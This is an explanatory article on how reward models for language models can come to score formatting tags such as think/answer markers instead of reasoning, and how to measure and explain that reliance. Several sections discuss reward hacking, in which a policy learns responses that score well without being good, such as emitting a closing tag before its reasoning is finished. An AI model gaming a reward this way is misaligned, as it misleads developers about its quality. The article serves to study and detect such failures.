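# Reward Models That Score Formatting Tags Instead of Reasoning

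## How reward models are trained on whole responses

A reward model is trained to give a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Companies use these scores to train language models, choose among their answers and compare versions, because people cannot grade millions of responses by hand. The training data usually contain one label per response, or one comparison per pair of responses, without identifying which words led to the judgment. A reward model can therefore learn to base its score on the fixed tags around a piece of reasoning and give little or no weight to the reasoning itself.

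### From tokens to one number

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. For each token it computes a hidden representation, a long list of numbers that depends on that token and everything before it. A final layer normally turns this list into probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, developers replace that layer with a much smaller one, the scalar head, which turns the list into a single number. OpenAI built the reward model for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, this way. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), it had 6 billion parameters because training one with 175 billion could be unstable.

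The input is a prompt $x$ followed by a response $y$. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, write the score as

$$R(x,y) = \langle u, h_{x,y} \rangle$$

where $h_{x,y}$ is the hidden representation of the prompt and response together and $u$ is a list of learned weights of the same length. The product of the two lists, entry by entry, adds up to the score. In practice $h_{x,y}$ comes from the last token, often a marker for the end of the text, because only there does the representation depend on the whole response. The score arrives without any breakdown by word or line.

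### The Bradley-Terry loss

Reward models are usually trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one "chosen" and one "rejected". For InstructGPT, hired labellers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The labels were noisy, with labellers agreeing with one another about 73% of the time. A model can also provide the labels. For the helpfulness reward model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, an earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair four times. The team shuffled the order of the two responses to guard against position bias and kept only the pairs with a clear winner. To guard against length bias, they also made sure that chosen and rejected responses had comparable lengths, and the final dataset had 66,000 pairs.

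To turn such pairs into a loss, developers borrow a model of preference from Bradley and Terry, two statisticians who published it in 1952. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the loss from it. Suppose each item has a positive strength $p$, and a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Write each strength as $e^{R}$, so that $R$ can be any number, and divide top and bottom by $e^{R_i}$. The probability becomes $\sigma(R_i - R_j)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then makes the observed choices as probable as it can, by minimising

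$$L = -\log \sigma\big(R(\text{chosen}) - R(\text{rejected})\big).$$

If the chosen response in a pair scores 3.5 and the rejected one 1.5, the margin is 2. Since $e^{-2}$ is about 0.135, the model's probability for the observed choice is $1/1.135$, or about 0.88, and the loss is $-\log 0.88$, or about 0.13. If the two scores were equal, the probability would be 0.5 and the loss 0.69. If they were swapped, the probability would fall to 0.12 and the loss would rise to 2.13. Training therefore changes the scores much more for pairs in the wrong order than for pairs that already have a large margin in the right order.

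The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so 103.5 and 101.5 give the same loss as 3.5 and 1.5. A single score therefore means nothing until a zero point is set. The InstructGPT team set it by shifting all scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero.

A loss of this kind is a whole-response objective, which the literature calls "sequence-level". It uses only the total score of each of the two responses, so it does not specify how much any one token contributes.

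### Four relatives

As of September 2026, Lambert still describes the Bradley-Terry model with a scalar head as the most common type of reward model. Four other designs matter here, mainly because they differ in where the label is applied and where the score comes from.

A **process reward model** scores each step of a solution. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label the steps of mathematical solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Their model predicts, after the last token of each step, whether the step is correct. The solution's score is the product of those probabilities, so steps at 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5 give 0.43. They compared this model with an outcome reward model, which had learned only from whether the final answer was right. Lightman and colleagues point out that outcome labels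 count a solution as correct even if it reaches the right answer through bad reasoning. Step labels avoid much of this problem, but collecting them can take far more computation. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, estimate that one automatic method of collecting them takes nearly 39 times as much computation as training an outcome model. Step labels also don't score individual words. In *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025), for example, the label goes on the last token of each step, and every other token in the step gets a zero.

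The **token classifier** gives every token a score but learns from one label per response. Lambert traces it to the 2021 paper by Cobbe and colleagues that introduced GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. In the standard version, training copies the response's label, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, onto each of its tokens. A simpler version averages the token scores first and applies the label once:

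$$R(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t, \qquad L = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma(R) & \text{if the response is correct} \\ -\log\,(1-\sigma(R)) & \text{if it is incorrect} \end{cases}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and each $r_t$ is a token-level reward. Cobbe and colleagues hoped that scoring every token would push the model to judge the reasoning throughout. The label does not distinguish the decisive calculation from the punctuation around it, even though a plot of $r_t$ along a response looks like a line-by-line grade. Lambert notes that training uses only the final answer and ignores errors in the reasoning.

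An **implicit reward model** has no head. Its score comes from the probabilities that a language model assigns to the response:

$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy from before training, and $\beta$ is a fixed constant. A response scores high if training has made it more probable. Direct preference optimization, a popular way to train language models without a separate reward model, puts this quantity straight into the Bradley-Terry loss. The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so the logarithm is a sum, and each token has its own share. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value Yuan and colleagues used, a token whose probability has risen from 0.5 to 0.8 contributes $0.05 \times \log 1.6$, about 0.024. They trained such models on 33,000 mathematics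 problems with eight solutions each, using only whole-response labels, and then read off scores for the single steps. Razin and colleagues found that these models depend more on superficial token-level cues than models with a scalar head do.

The last related method is the **language model as a judge**. It needs no reward training, only a prompt that contains the question and two answers and asks for a short explanation and a verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) made the method popular and documented its weaknesses. Most of the judges it tested favoured whichever answer came first. Padding an answer's numbered list with repetition could also win a better verdict, though this worked much less often on GPT-4 than on the others. *Judging the Judges* (2026) finds that the bias towards long answers differs between model families, so a correction tuned on one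 provider's judge may fail on another's.

A hybrid method prompts the language model to judge whether a response is good and uses the probability of the token "Yes" as the score. Researchers use the term "generative reward models" for both this method and language models trained as judges. Lambert writes that generative reward models tend to score lower than ordinary ones on the standard tests, but Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) report in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that they generalize better to unfamiliar data. Both can be true, since the standard tests may not contain much unfamiliar data.

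### Tags, and rules that reward them

Many of the responses that reward models now score have a fixed frame. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the precursor of R1, its prompt told the model to reason first and answer afterwards, and to enclose each part in tags, which are short labels in angle brackets. With the tags in words, the template runs:

> (open "think") reasoning process here (close "think") (open "answer") answer here (close "answer")

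For the question "What is 17 times 3?", the reasoning might be "ten threes are 30, seven threes are 21" and the answer "51". A different question would change the reasoning and the answer, but all four tags would stay the same. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (November 2026) reprints this template.

DeepSeek also rewarded the tags on purpose. For reasoning tasks, it summed two rule-based rewards with equal weight, an accuracy reward for a correct final answer and a format reward for putting the reasoning between its tags. If each is worth one point, a correct response in the right format earns 2 and a wrong one in the right format earns 1. Lambert lists Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork OR-1 among the other models whose developers added a format reward. The format reward is useful because it helps a program find where the reasoning stops. It is unlikely to mislead the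 developers, because they chose its size and check correctness separately.

A learned reward model can score formatting tags even though nobody added a term for them. Its labels were meant to reflect correctness or helpfulness, but tags were more common in responses that received good labels. The resulting bonus for tags is hidden in the score that developers treat as a measure of quality, so they have to look for it.

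DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because the team had observed that they invite reward hacking in large-scale training, meaning that the language model finds responses that score well without being good. It did use them for general requests, where no rule can check the answer, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage, because longer use could lead to hacking there too. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary that the user gets, while the safety model scored the whole response, including the reasoning. A reward model can reward formatting tags only if they are in its input.

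### Where the scores go

The most consequential use of reward models is in reinforcement learning. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. In InstructGPT, the reward model gave one score at the end of each response, and the team subtracted a penalty for drifting from the starting model, $\beta \log(\pi_{\text{RL}}/\pi_{\text{SFT}})$, where $\pi_{\text{RL}}$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ the starting model. Such a penalty is useful because, as Pan and colleagues explain, a changing policy writes responses increasingly unlike those the reward model was trained on, so the scores for them are extrapolations. Rules now supply much of the reward in mathematics and programming, but reward models still supply it in open-ended tasks, the setting that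 *RRC* (2026) studies.

Best-of-n selection leaves the policy alone. It draws $n$ responses to a prompt, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives the expected reward of the procedure, with $K$ for the number of draws, as

$$J_K(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i \le K} r(x, y_i)\Big],$$

an average over prompts and over independent draws from the policy $\pi$. The gain can be large. If a policy solves a problem one time in ten, 16 independent attempts include at least one correct solution with probability $1 - 0.9^{16}$, about 81%. But somebody has to pick it out, and for this reason Lightman and colleagues used best-of-n as their test of a reward model. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 attempts per question, their process model picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time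 and their outcome model 63.8%, against 61.3% for a plain majority vote among the answers.

More attempts also raise the chance that the reward model gives a bad response a high score. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) compared a strong and a weak reward model on the same small language model, and results with the weak one got worse at large $n$.

Developers filter training data in much the same way. In rejection sampling, they generate perhaps 10 to 30 responses per prompt, keep the ones with the highest scores and train the language model on those. The language model then learns to imitate these responses, even if the reward model scored them highly for bad reasons.

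Reward model scores are also used for evaluation. The InstructGPT team used them to choose among saved versions of a model. Two team members also held a contest to find the best introductory text for prompting GPT-3, and the winner was the text with the highest average score from the reward model.

A standard test of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of unseen pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score, with ties counting half. Like the loss, accuracy depends only on the two responses' total scores. InstructGPT's reward models had an accuracy of 69.6% on preferences from labellers whose choices were not used in training, and 72.4% on preferences from the labellers who supplied the training data.

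## What it means for a reward model to rely on an artifact

Accuracy on unseen pairs does not show which part of a response earned the score. Comparing the average scores of responses with and without tags does not isolate the effect of tags if the two groups also differ in some other way, as they often will. For instance, the tagged responses may come from a newer language model that also reasons better. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) calls this comparison the naive method.

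### Adding and removing the pattern

The alternative is to intervene: take a response, add or remove the artifact, leave everything else as it was, and see how far the score moves. Reber and colleagues borrow the name for the average of such changes, the average treatment effect, from the study of cause and effect:

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big]$$

Here $X$ is the prompt, and $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are the same response with and without the artifact. A reward model relies on the artifact to the extent that adding or removing it changes the score.

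Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for correct reasoning and 0.5 for tags, and that 80% of the tagged responses and 40% of the untagged ones are correct. The tagged responses then average 2.1 and the untagged ones 0.8, so naively comparing the averages gives a tag effect of 1.3. But adding tags to any one response raises its score by only 0.5. A model with no bonus for tags would still average 1.6 on the tagged responses and 0.8 on the others. That gap would not need correcting, because it would arise only from the tagged responses in this dataset being correct more often.

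Reber and colleagues produced the same confusion on purpose. They added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then scored the reviews with a published reward model. Typos should lower the score, but the first letter should not affect it. As the typos increased, the naive method showed a growing penalty for starting with a vowel, while an estimate based on rewriting the reviews stayed near zero.

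The average effect of tags on the score can be zero even when the model relies on them throughout, for example if they add a point on mathematics problems and subtract a point on letters of condolence. Removing tags from responses that had them may also give a different figure from adding them to responses that did not. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) therefore records the absolute change in the margin between two responses, and whether their order flips. In the earlier pair, the responses scored 3.5 and 1.5. If removing the formatting lowers the chosen response to 2.5, the margin halves but the order stays the same. If it lowers the chosen response to 1.2, the order flips, which means the preference depended on the formatting.

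A single pair of answers is limited evidence that a reward model relies on an artifact. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) shows two answers to the question of why leaves change colour in autumn. One is long, has bold text and attributes the change to an invented "autumn hormone". The other is short, plain and correct. A reward model scored the false answer higher, at −3.0312 against −3.0468. The answers differ in formatting and content, so the gap combines the effects of both. Shinoda and colleagues then fixed the activity of the neurons most strongly correlated with five surface features, so that it was the same for both answers. With this change the correct answer scored higher, which is better evidence that the model relied on surface features.

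Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use a definition that doesn't require editing responses. They approximate the reward as a weighted sum of measured features, such as length and expressed confidence, over a set of responses, and call the weights "linear reliance". This takes less work, but it is a refined form of correlation. As they point out, the weights depend on the set of responses as well as on the reward model. The weights also absorb the effects of relevant features that nobody measured. In the invented example, a fit with a constant term and tags, but no measure of correctness, would give tags a weight of 1.3.

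### The ideal of invariance

If a feature has no bearing on quality, its effect on the score should be zero. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, gave this requirement its usual form, and Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, applied it to reward models:

$$r(T(z)) = r(T(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

where $T$ is the prompt and response together and $z$ is the value of the irrelevant feature, for instance "tags" or "no tags". This is stricter than an average effect of zero, since every single response has to keep its score.

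The papers explain the requirement with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) draws arrows from the prompt and response to two groups of factors, one that matters to the true reward and one that contains things like length and style. Arrows run from both groups to the predicted reward, but the arrow from length and style should not be there. Wang and colleagues add the human labeller, with an arrow from the irrelevant feature straight to the preference label, because people's judgments are biased too. A reward model that reproduced such labels perfectly would reproduce the bias, so agreement with the labels cannot be the standard for judging its errors.

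*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest alternative standard. It assumes that the true reward depends only on the question and on attributes such as factuality and relevance. That dependence would hold if the data were collected again with different labellers and language models, but the correlation between reward and formatting might not. The paper also requires the score to respond when the reasoning gets worse, because a model that gave every response a zero would be perfectly invariant to tags. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) likewise distinguishes invariance tests, which change something irrelevant, from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should alter the verdict.

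Yang and colleagues write their ideal as statistical independence between the reward and the irrelevant factors. They mean that changing those factors should not change the score, which is a different condition called invariance. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) illustrates the difference with restaurant reviews. If reviewers like pizza, the word "pizza" predicts a positive review, but replacing it with "sushi" doesn't change the sentiment. If negation is equally common in positive and negative reviews, "wasn't" predicts nothing by itself, but deleting it reverses the meaning. Veitch and colleagues prove that invariance implies certain kinds of independence under their causal graphs, but the converse is false. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) finds that independence doesn't limit how far a model can be from invariance.

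When tagged responses contain better reasoning, a reward model that ignored the tags would still score them higher on average, and forcing its scores to be independent of tags would make it less accurate. Researchers resort to independence because they can check it without edited responses, which are hard to make for a feature like length but easy to make for tags, since a short program can delete the tags.

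### Four patterns that may deserve a reward

A reward model should be invariant only to features that do not affect quality, and Veitch and colleagues treat identifying those features as a judgment about the particular problem. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes irrelevant features from necessary ones. The director's name in a film review is irrelevant to whether the review is positive, so a classifier should ignore it. The word "not" is often necessary for the right verdict but never sufficient, so a classifier has to use it together with the surrounding words. Formatting can likewise be necessary, but not sufficient, for judging a response correctly.

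If a prompt requires the reasoning to be in tags, a response without them has disobeyed an instruction, and a lower score is correct. Reber and colleagues allow for this by letting an attribute depend on the prompt. For example, a recipe is a helpful answer to a question about cooking but an unhelpful answer to one about history. To check for reliance on an artifact, one can score the same tagged and untagged responses under two prompts, one that requires tags and one that does not mention them. If the tagged responses score higher only under the first prompt, the reward model is scoring instruction-following, whereas a similar bonus under both shows reliance on an artifact. Developers may also reward the format by a separate rule, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero, in which case a learned bonus counts the tags twice.

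A numbered list is harder to judge, because the numbering can improve the answer itself. Somebody changing a bicycle tyre needs the steps in order and has to find their place again after looking away. The graph used by Veitch and colleagues allows for this by including a part of the text that is both affected by the feature and relevant to the label. In their example, an enthusiastic reviewer writes a longer and more detailed review, which helps other customers more. But numbering does nothing for a yes-or-no question, and it can break up a connected argument. The preference for lists that other researchers have measured across all prompts therefore combines deserved and undeserved rewards. A list should have a large effect on the reward where the order matters and a near-zero or negative effect elsewhere.

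In mathematics, language models often put the final answer in a box so that a program, the parser, can find it and compare it with the answer key. If the parser counts unboxed answers as wrong, the verdict is 1 for a correct answer in a box and 0 for everything else, so a box helps only when the answer is correct. If 60% of the answers are correct, adding boxes to unboxed responses would raise the average verdict by 0.6, so boxes should also raise a reward model's average score on this task. The reward model should not add the same bonus for every box, because that would also raise the scores of wrong answers. If a person will read the solution, the box matters little and should have little effect on the score.

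The closing tag after the reasoning is correlated with a response's quality but does not cause it. A response that reaches the length limit in the middle of a calculation has no closing tag and usually no answer. Adding the tag would not finish the calculation, and deleting it from a finished response would not remove the answer. A reward model that receives the whole response can score the answer directly, so the tag should hardly matter, with some exceptions. Some software shows users only the text after the closing tag, and would show them nothing if the tag were missing. A reward model might also receive only the reasoning, in which case the tag may be the best available evidence that the reasoning is complete. Using that evidence makes the scores more accurate, but it becomes a fault if someone trains a policy on those scores, because the policy can learn to write the tag before the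 reasoning is complete.

### Length bias and reward hacking

A reward model can also rely on length. By the standard in *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), length should make no difference when correctness is the same. For grade-school mathematics problems, the paper uses a concise correct answer (171 words on average), a verbose correct answer (477) and an incorrect answer (184). An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or verbose. An older model favoured the verbose version, while several newer ones penalised it, probably because their developers had curated the training data against verbosity.

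Some of the length bias reported in the literature may not exist, since Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length with their rewrites than with the naive method. Some of it may also be legitimate. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often prefer detailed answers and sometimes ask for them. A reward model can penalise length and still reward tags, which add only a few tokens. To rule out length as the explanation for an effect of tags, researchers can replace the tags with neutral text of the same length.

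Reward hacking is something the policy does. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines it by comparison with a base policy. The reward being optimised must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs if optimising it produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy had. A reward model can rely on tags without reward hacking occurring. If the policy puts the same tags in every response and every response earns the same bonus for them, the bonus cancels out of every comparison and the policy can't exploit it.

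*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) uses a term closer to reliance, "reward misidentification", for a learned reward that does well on test data but leads to bad behaviour when optimised. In one of the paper's simulations, a robot arm had to reach a target. The learned reward ranked 96.6% of test pairs correctly, but the policy trained on it succeeded in 10% of attempts, compared with 82.7% for a policy trained on the true reward. Misidentification in this sense shows only after a policy has been trained, whereas reliance on tags can be measured beforehand on stored responses.

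### Can form and content be separated?

All of this assumes that one can change a response's form without changing its content, but there are good reasons to doubt this. Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to change only how a review began, but it also corrected the typos, and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Liu and colleagues concede that their rule-based edits may still remove useful information. Eisenstein makes the more fundamental objection that "spurious" has no useful meaning without knowledge of the task. In his restaurant reviews, both "wasn't" and "delicious" affect the sentiment, and neither correlation nor intervention identifies one of them as superficial. Lamparth and colleagues add that one cannot fully determine which features are spurious from preference data alone.

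Deleting literal tags leaves the rest of the text unchanged, but it also removes information. Without the tags, a tentative guess in the reasoning may look like part of the answer. An untagged response may also score lower only because it is unlike anything in the training data. Replacing the tags with plain headings such as "Reasoning" and "Answer" would remove the exact strings but keep the boundary between the two parts. If the score still fell, a lost boundary could not be the reason, but unfamiliar formatting still might be.

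Even if the objection is right and no edit changes form alone, the measurement still shows how much a particular edit changed the score. Whether that change was a mistake becomes debatable, and to decide, somebody has to say whether the edit made the response better or worse for the task. This is often easy. If the task is to get the mathematics right and a wrong answer in tags outscores a correct answer without them, the reward model has made an error on any view of form and content. But if the edit adds a numbered list that some readers find helpful and others do not, the definition gives the size of the effect without settling whether the change was a mistake.

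## Why the training loss does not determine where the reward sits

Adding and removing tags shows how much a trained reward model relies on them, but not how a model that ranks its training pairs correctly could give tags so much of the score. Part of the reason is that the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the margin between the two responses' scores, and many different assignments of reward to tokens produce the same margin.

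### Two changes that leave the loss alone

Write the score of a response as the sum of its token-level rewards, $R(x,y) = \sum_t r_t$. The margin for a pair is then

$$\sum_t r_t^{\text{chosen}} - \sum_t r_t^{\text{rejected}}.$$

In the pair that scored 3.5 and 1.5, suppose the chosen response got 3 for its reasoning and 0.5 for its answer. If the model instead assigned all 3.5 to the closing tag, the margin and the loss would stay the same. Adding the same constant to both scores also leaves the loss unchanged, and the model could assign that constant to any token, including a tag that both responses contain.

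*A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model trained only on complete responses may give an unfinished response any score. The proof is based on counting unknowns. A response of 500 tokens has 500 token rewards but only one total, so 499 of the rewards can take any value if the remaining one makes up the difference. In the paper's extreme example, the last token carries the whole reward and every other token gets zero. The paper is about guided generation, in which a reward model scores the candidates for each next token while the language model writes. The reward model in the extreme example would give no guidance until the last token, even if it ranked every pair of complete responses correctly.

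### Potential-based shaping

Researchers in reinforcement learning met the same freedom long before language models. A robot that earns a point only when it reaches a door learns slowly, so a designer may add points for every step towards the door. If steps away from it cost nothing, the robot can earn more by pacing back and forth than by leaving. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pay the agent the change in potential when it moves from $s$ to $s'$:

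$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $a$ is the action and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. Without discounting, pacing back and forth now earns nothing overall, because each step away loses what the step forward earned. Ng and colleagues proved that such a change never alters which policy is best. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other added reward may alter it, except one that only rescales the original reward.

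In text generation, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and there is usually no discount. Over a whole response the potentials cancel in neighbouring pairs, leaving only the last and the first:

$$\sum_t r'_t = \sum_t r_t + \Phi(\text{finished response}) - \Phi(\text{prompt})$$

If every finished response has zero potential, the total reward changes by $-\Phi(\text{prompt})$. This change is the same for every response to that prompt, so the margin between two responses is unaffected. The potentials at intermediate tokens determine where in the response the reward appears. Moving reward between tokens and adding a constant to both responses are therefore special cases of the same operation. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that rewards related in this way produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy.

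If a model redistributes reward within every possible response but keeps each response's total the same, the rankings and the best-of-n choice do not change. Only a plot of the token rewards looks different. The tag can cause a wrong ranking only if the model also scores responses that its training data did not cover.

### What comparisons can identify

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines how much of a reward function could be recovered from unlimited data. It proves that noisy comparisons of complete trajectories, which follow the Bradley-Terry formula, determine the reward except for two kinds of change. The first is potential-based shaping with the same potential at every starting point. In preference data for language models, both responses answer the same prompt, so a different constant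 can also be added to the reward for each prompt. The second is any change to the reward on steps that no trajectory from a starting point can reach.

If every response in a preference dataset has tags, then a response that ends without them is unreachable in the training data. No comparison involves it, so the loss does not constrain its score. Skalse and colleagues remark that if a learned reward is used in an environment with very different reachable states, its values there depend mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, meaning its tendency to settle on some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

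More comparisons of the same kind would not help, but comparing fragments of trajectories, including single steps, could. Skalse and colleagues prove that these comparisons determine the reward of every possible step, given unlimited data and judges whose errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. However, people find it hard to say which of two half-finished answers is better.

Rashid and colleagues assume, without asking people, that if one response beat another, each beginning of the winner also beats the loser's beginning of the same length, and they train on those pairs. On summaries of Reddit posts, guidance from the resulting model raised the average reward, as scored by a separate reward model, to 2.36, from 1.57 with a model trained only on complete responses. In dialogue the improvement was small, from −0.97 to −0.88, and not statistically significant. The experiments support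 the theorem's practical warning for summaries, but they don't show that undetermined scores do harm everywhere.

### A bonus that cancels in training

To say how much of a response's reward lies on its tags, let $A$ be the set of tag tokens. The reward mass on $A$ is

$$M_A(y) = \frac{\sum_{t \in A} |r_t|}{\sum_{t} |r_t|}.$$

The absolute values stop a large bonus and a large penalty from cancelling out. Reward mass on an artifact is hidden if neither the training loss nor an ordinary accuracy test reveals it.

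Suppose that correct reasoning earns 2 and wrong reasoning 0, and that a closing tag, present in every training response, earns 5.

| Response | Reasoning | Tag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, tagged | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Wrong, tagged | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Correct, untagged | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong, untagged | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training compares only tagged responses, where a correct one scores 7 and a wrong one scores 5, a margin of 2. The tag accounts for 5 of the correct response's 7 points, or 71%. If it added nothing, the scores would be 2 and 0, and the margin would still be 2. Accuracy on unseen tagged pairs would be 100% either way. But with the tag worth 5, a correct response without it scores 2, while a wrong response with it scores 5. The reward model then gives the correct response a probability of $\sigma(-3)$, about 0.05, of being the better one.

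Any tag reward above 2 would cause this error, and the loss sets no upper or lower limit on the tag reward. With a tag reward of −5, a wrong untagged response (0) would score higher than a correct tagged one (−3).

The loss is the same whether the tag reward is 5 or zero, because the margin is 2 at every value of the tag reward. The slope of the loss with respect to the tag reward is therefore zero. If the tag reward were a separate parameter, training on these pairs would leave it at its initial value, and a penalty on large weights would shrink it. A real model learns a tag reward of 5 only if something else causes it, for instance if tags are more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones.

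Whether a fixed tag reward cancels exactly also depends on the design. If a model averages token rewards instead of adding them up, as some do, the tag reward cancels only when the two responses are equally long. A tag reward of 500 would add 5 to the score of a 100-token response but only 2 to that of a 250-token response. A loss computed on single responses labeled correct or incorrect depends on the total itself, so it does not allow a constant shift of the total. But a model trained on it could still put 5 on the tag and −5 on the first word without changing the total.

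### Presence and readout

Suppose a heat map of per-token rewards shows that most of a correct response's reward falls on the closing tag. The model may be rewarding the tag's presence, as in the example. But each token's hidden representation depends on everything before it, so the tag may also be a readout position, where the reward depends on the quality of the preceding reasoning. In the simplest such model, the reasoning tokens get a reward of 0, and the tag gets 2 after correct reasoning and 0 after wrong reasoning.

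| | Presence | Readout |
|---|---|---|
| Reward mass on the tag, correct response | 71% | 100% |
| Tag reward after correct reasoning | 5 | 2 |
| Tag reward after corrupted reasoning | 5 | 0 |
| Loss of score if the tag is removed, correct response | 5 | 2 |
| Loss of score if the tag is removed, wrong response | 5 | 0 |
| Margin between correct and wrong without tags | 2 | 0 |

The readout model has the higher reward mass on the tag, although it would never reward a policy for putting tags around wrong reasoning. High reward mass on a tag is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the model rewards formatting instead of reasoning.

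One way to tell the two models apart is to corrupt the reasoning, say by changing a digit in a calculation, and leave the tag in place. The total score falls by 2 in both models, but the tag's own reward stays at 5 if the model rewards the tag's presence and drops from 2 to 0 if the tag is a readout position. Another way is to remove the tag. The model that rewards its presence then scores correct and wrong responses lower by the same amount, so it can still rank untagged responses against each other. The model that uses the tag as a readout position gives both responses zero and can no longer distinguish them, unless another token, such as the last word of the answer, takes over that role. In that case, removing the tag may change very little.

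A tag's score can also combine a bonus for the tag's presence with a readout of whether the preceding reasoning is correct. For example, a tag that scores 5 after correct reasoning and 3 after wrong reasoning gets 3 for being present and 2 more when the reasoning is correct.

There is some evidence that token rewards reflect earlier text. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) derived token rewards from a language model trained on demonstrations and applied them to a problem about overtime pay. They altered the correct solution so that it multiplied by 2.2 instead of 1.2, which changed the answer from $460 to $510. The wrong digit got a low reward. The steps after it also got lower rewards than the matching steps in the correct solution, although their arithmetic was right given the mistake. This is one chosen example, but it shows that a low reward on a token doesn't necessarily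 mean the error is in that token.

The heat map also depends on which of the equivalent rewards the method displays. Rafailov and colleagues show that an implicit reward model, whose token rewards are log ratios of probabilities, represents one shaped version of the underlying reward. In this version, a dependence on tags can appear on tokens other than the tags. Suppose the constant $\beta$ is 0.05 and the reference model already gives the opening tag a probability of 0.99. The tag's reward is then at most $0.05 \times \log(1/0.99)$, about 0.0005. But if training makes every other opening a hundred times less likely, an untagged response loses $0.05 \times \log 100$, about 0.23, on its first word. The reward mass on the tag would be close to zero, and the heat map would show a penalty on a harmless word.

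### Scores before the last token

Most reward models have no token rewards to plot, since the scalar head reads only the last token. One can still apply the head at every position and treat the result as a score for the response so far. Call the score after $k$ tokens $s_k$, and set the score of an empty response to zero. The contribution of a token is the change in score when it arrives, $d_k = s_k - s_{k-1}$, and the contributions add up to the final score:

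$$\sum_{k=1}^{T} d_k = (s_1 - s_0) + (s_2 - s_1) + \dots + (s_T - s_{T-1}) = s_T$$

This is a telescoping sum because each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once. The sum is exact, which makes it easy to over-trust. Suppose the score is 0.5 after the opening tag, 2.5 after the reasoning, 3 after the closing tag and 3.5 after the answer. The contributions are 0.5, 2, 0.5 and 0.5, and the two tags hold 29% of the reward mass, measured in absolute values. If the score after the reasoning is −1 instead of 2.5, the contributions become 0.5, −1.5, 4 and 0.5. They still add up to 3.5, but the tags now hold 69% of the reward mass. The only score that changed is an intermediate one that ordinary training never used.

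*RED* (2024) reuses the head of an existing reward model to obtain token rewards for training a policy, and justifies this by potential-based shaping. The shaping result guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but not that each reward reflects the quality of its token.

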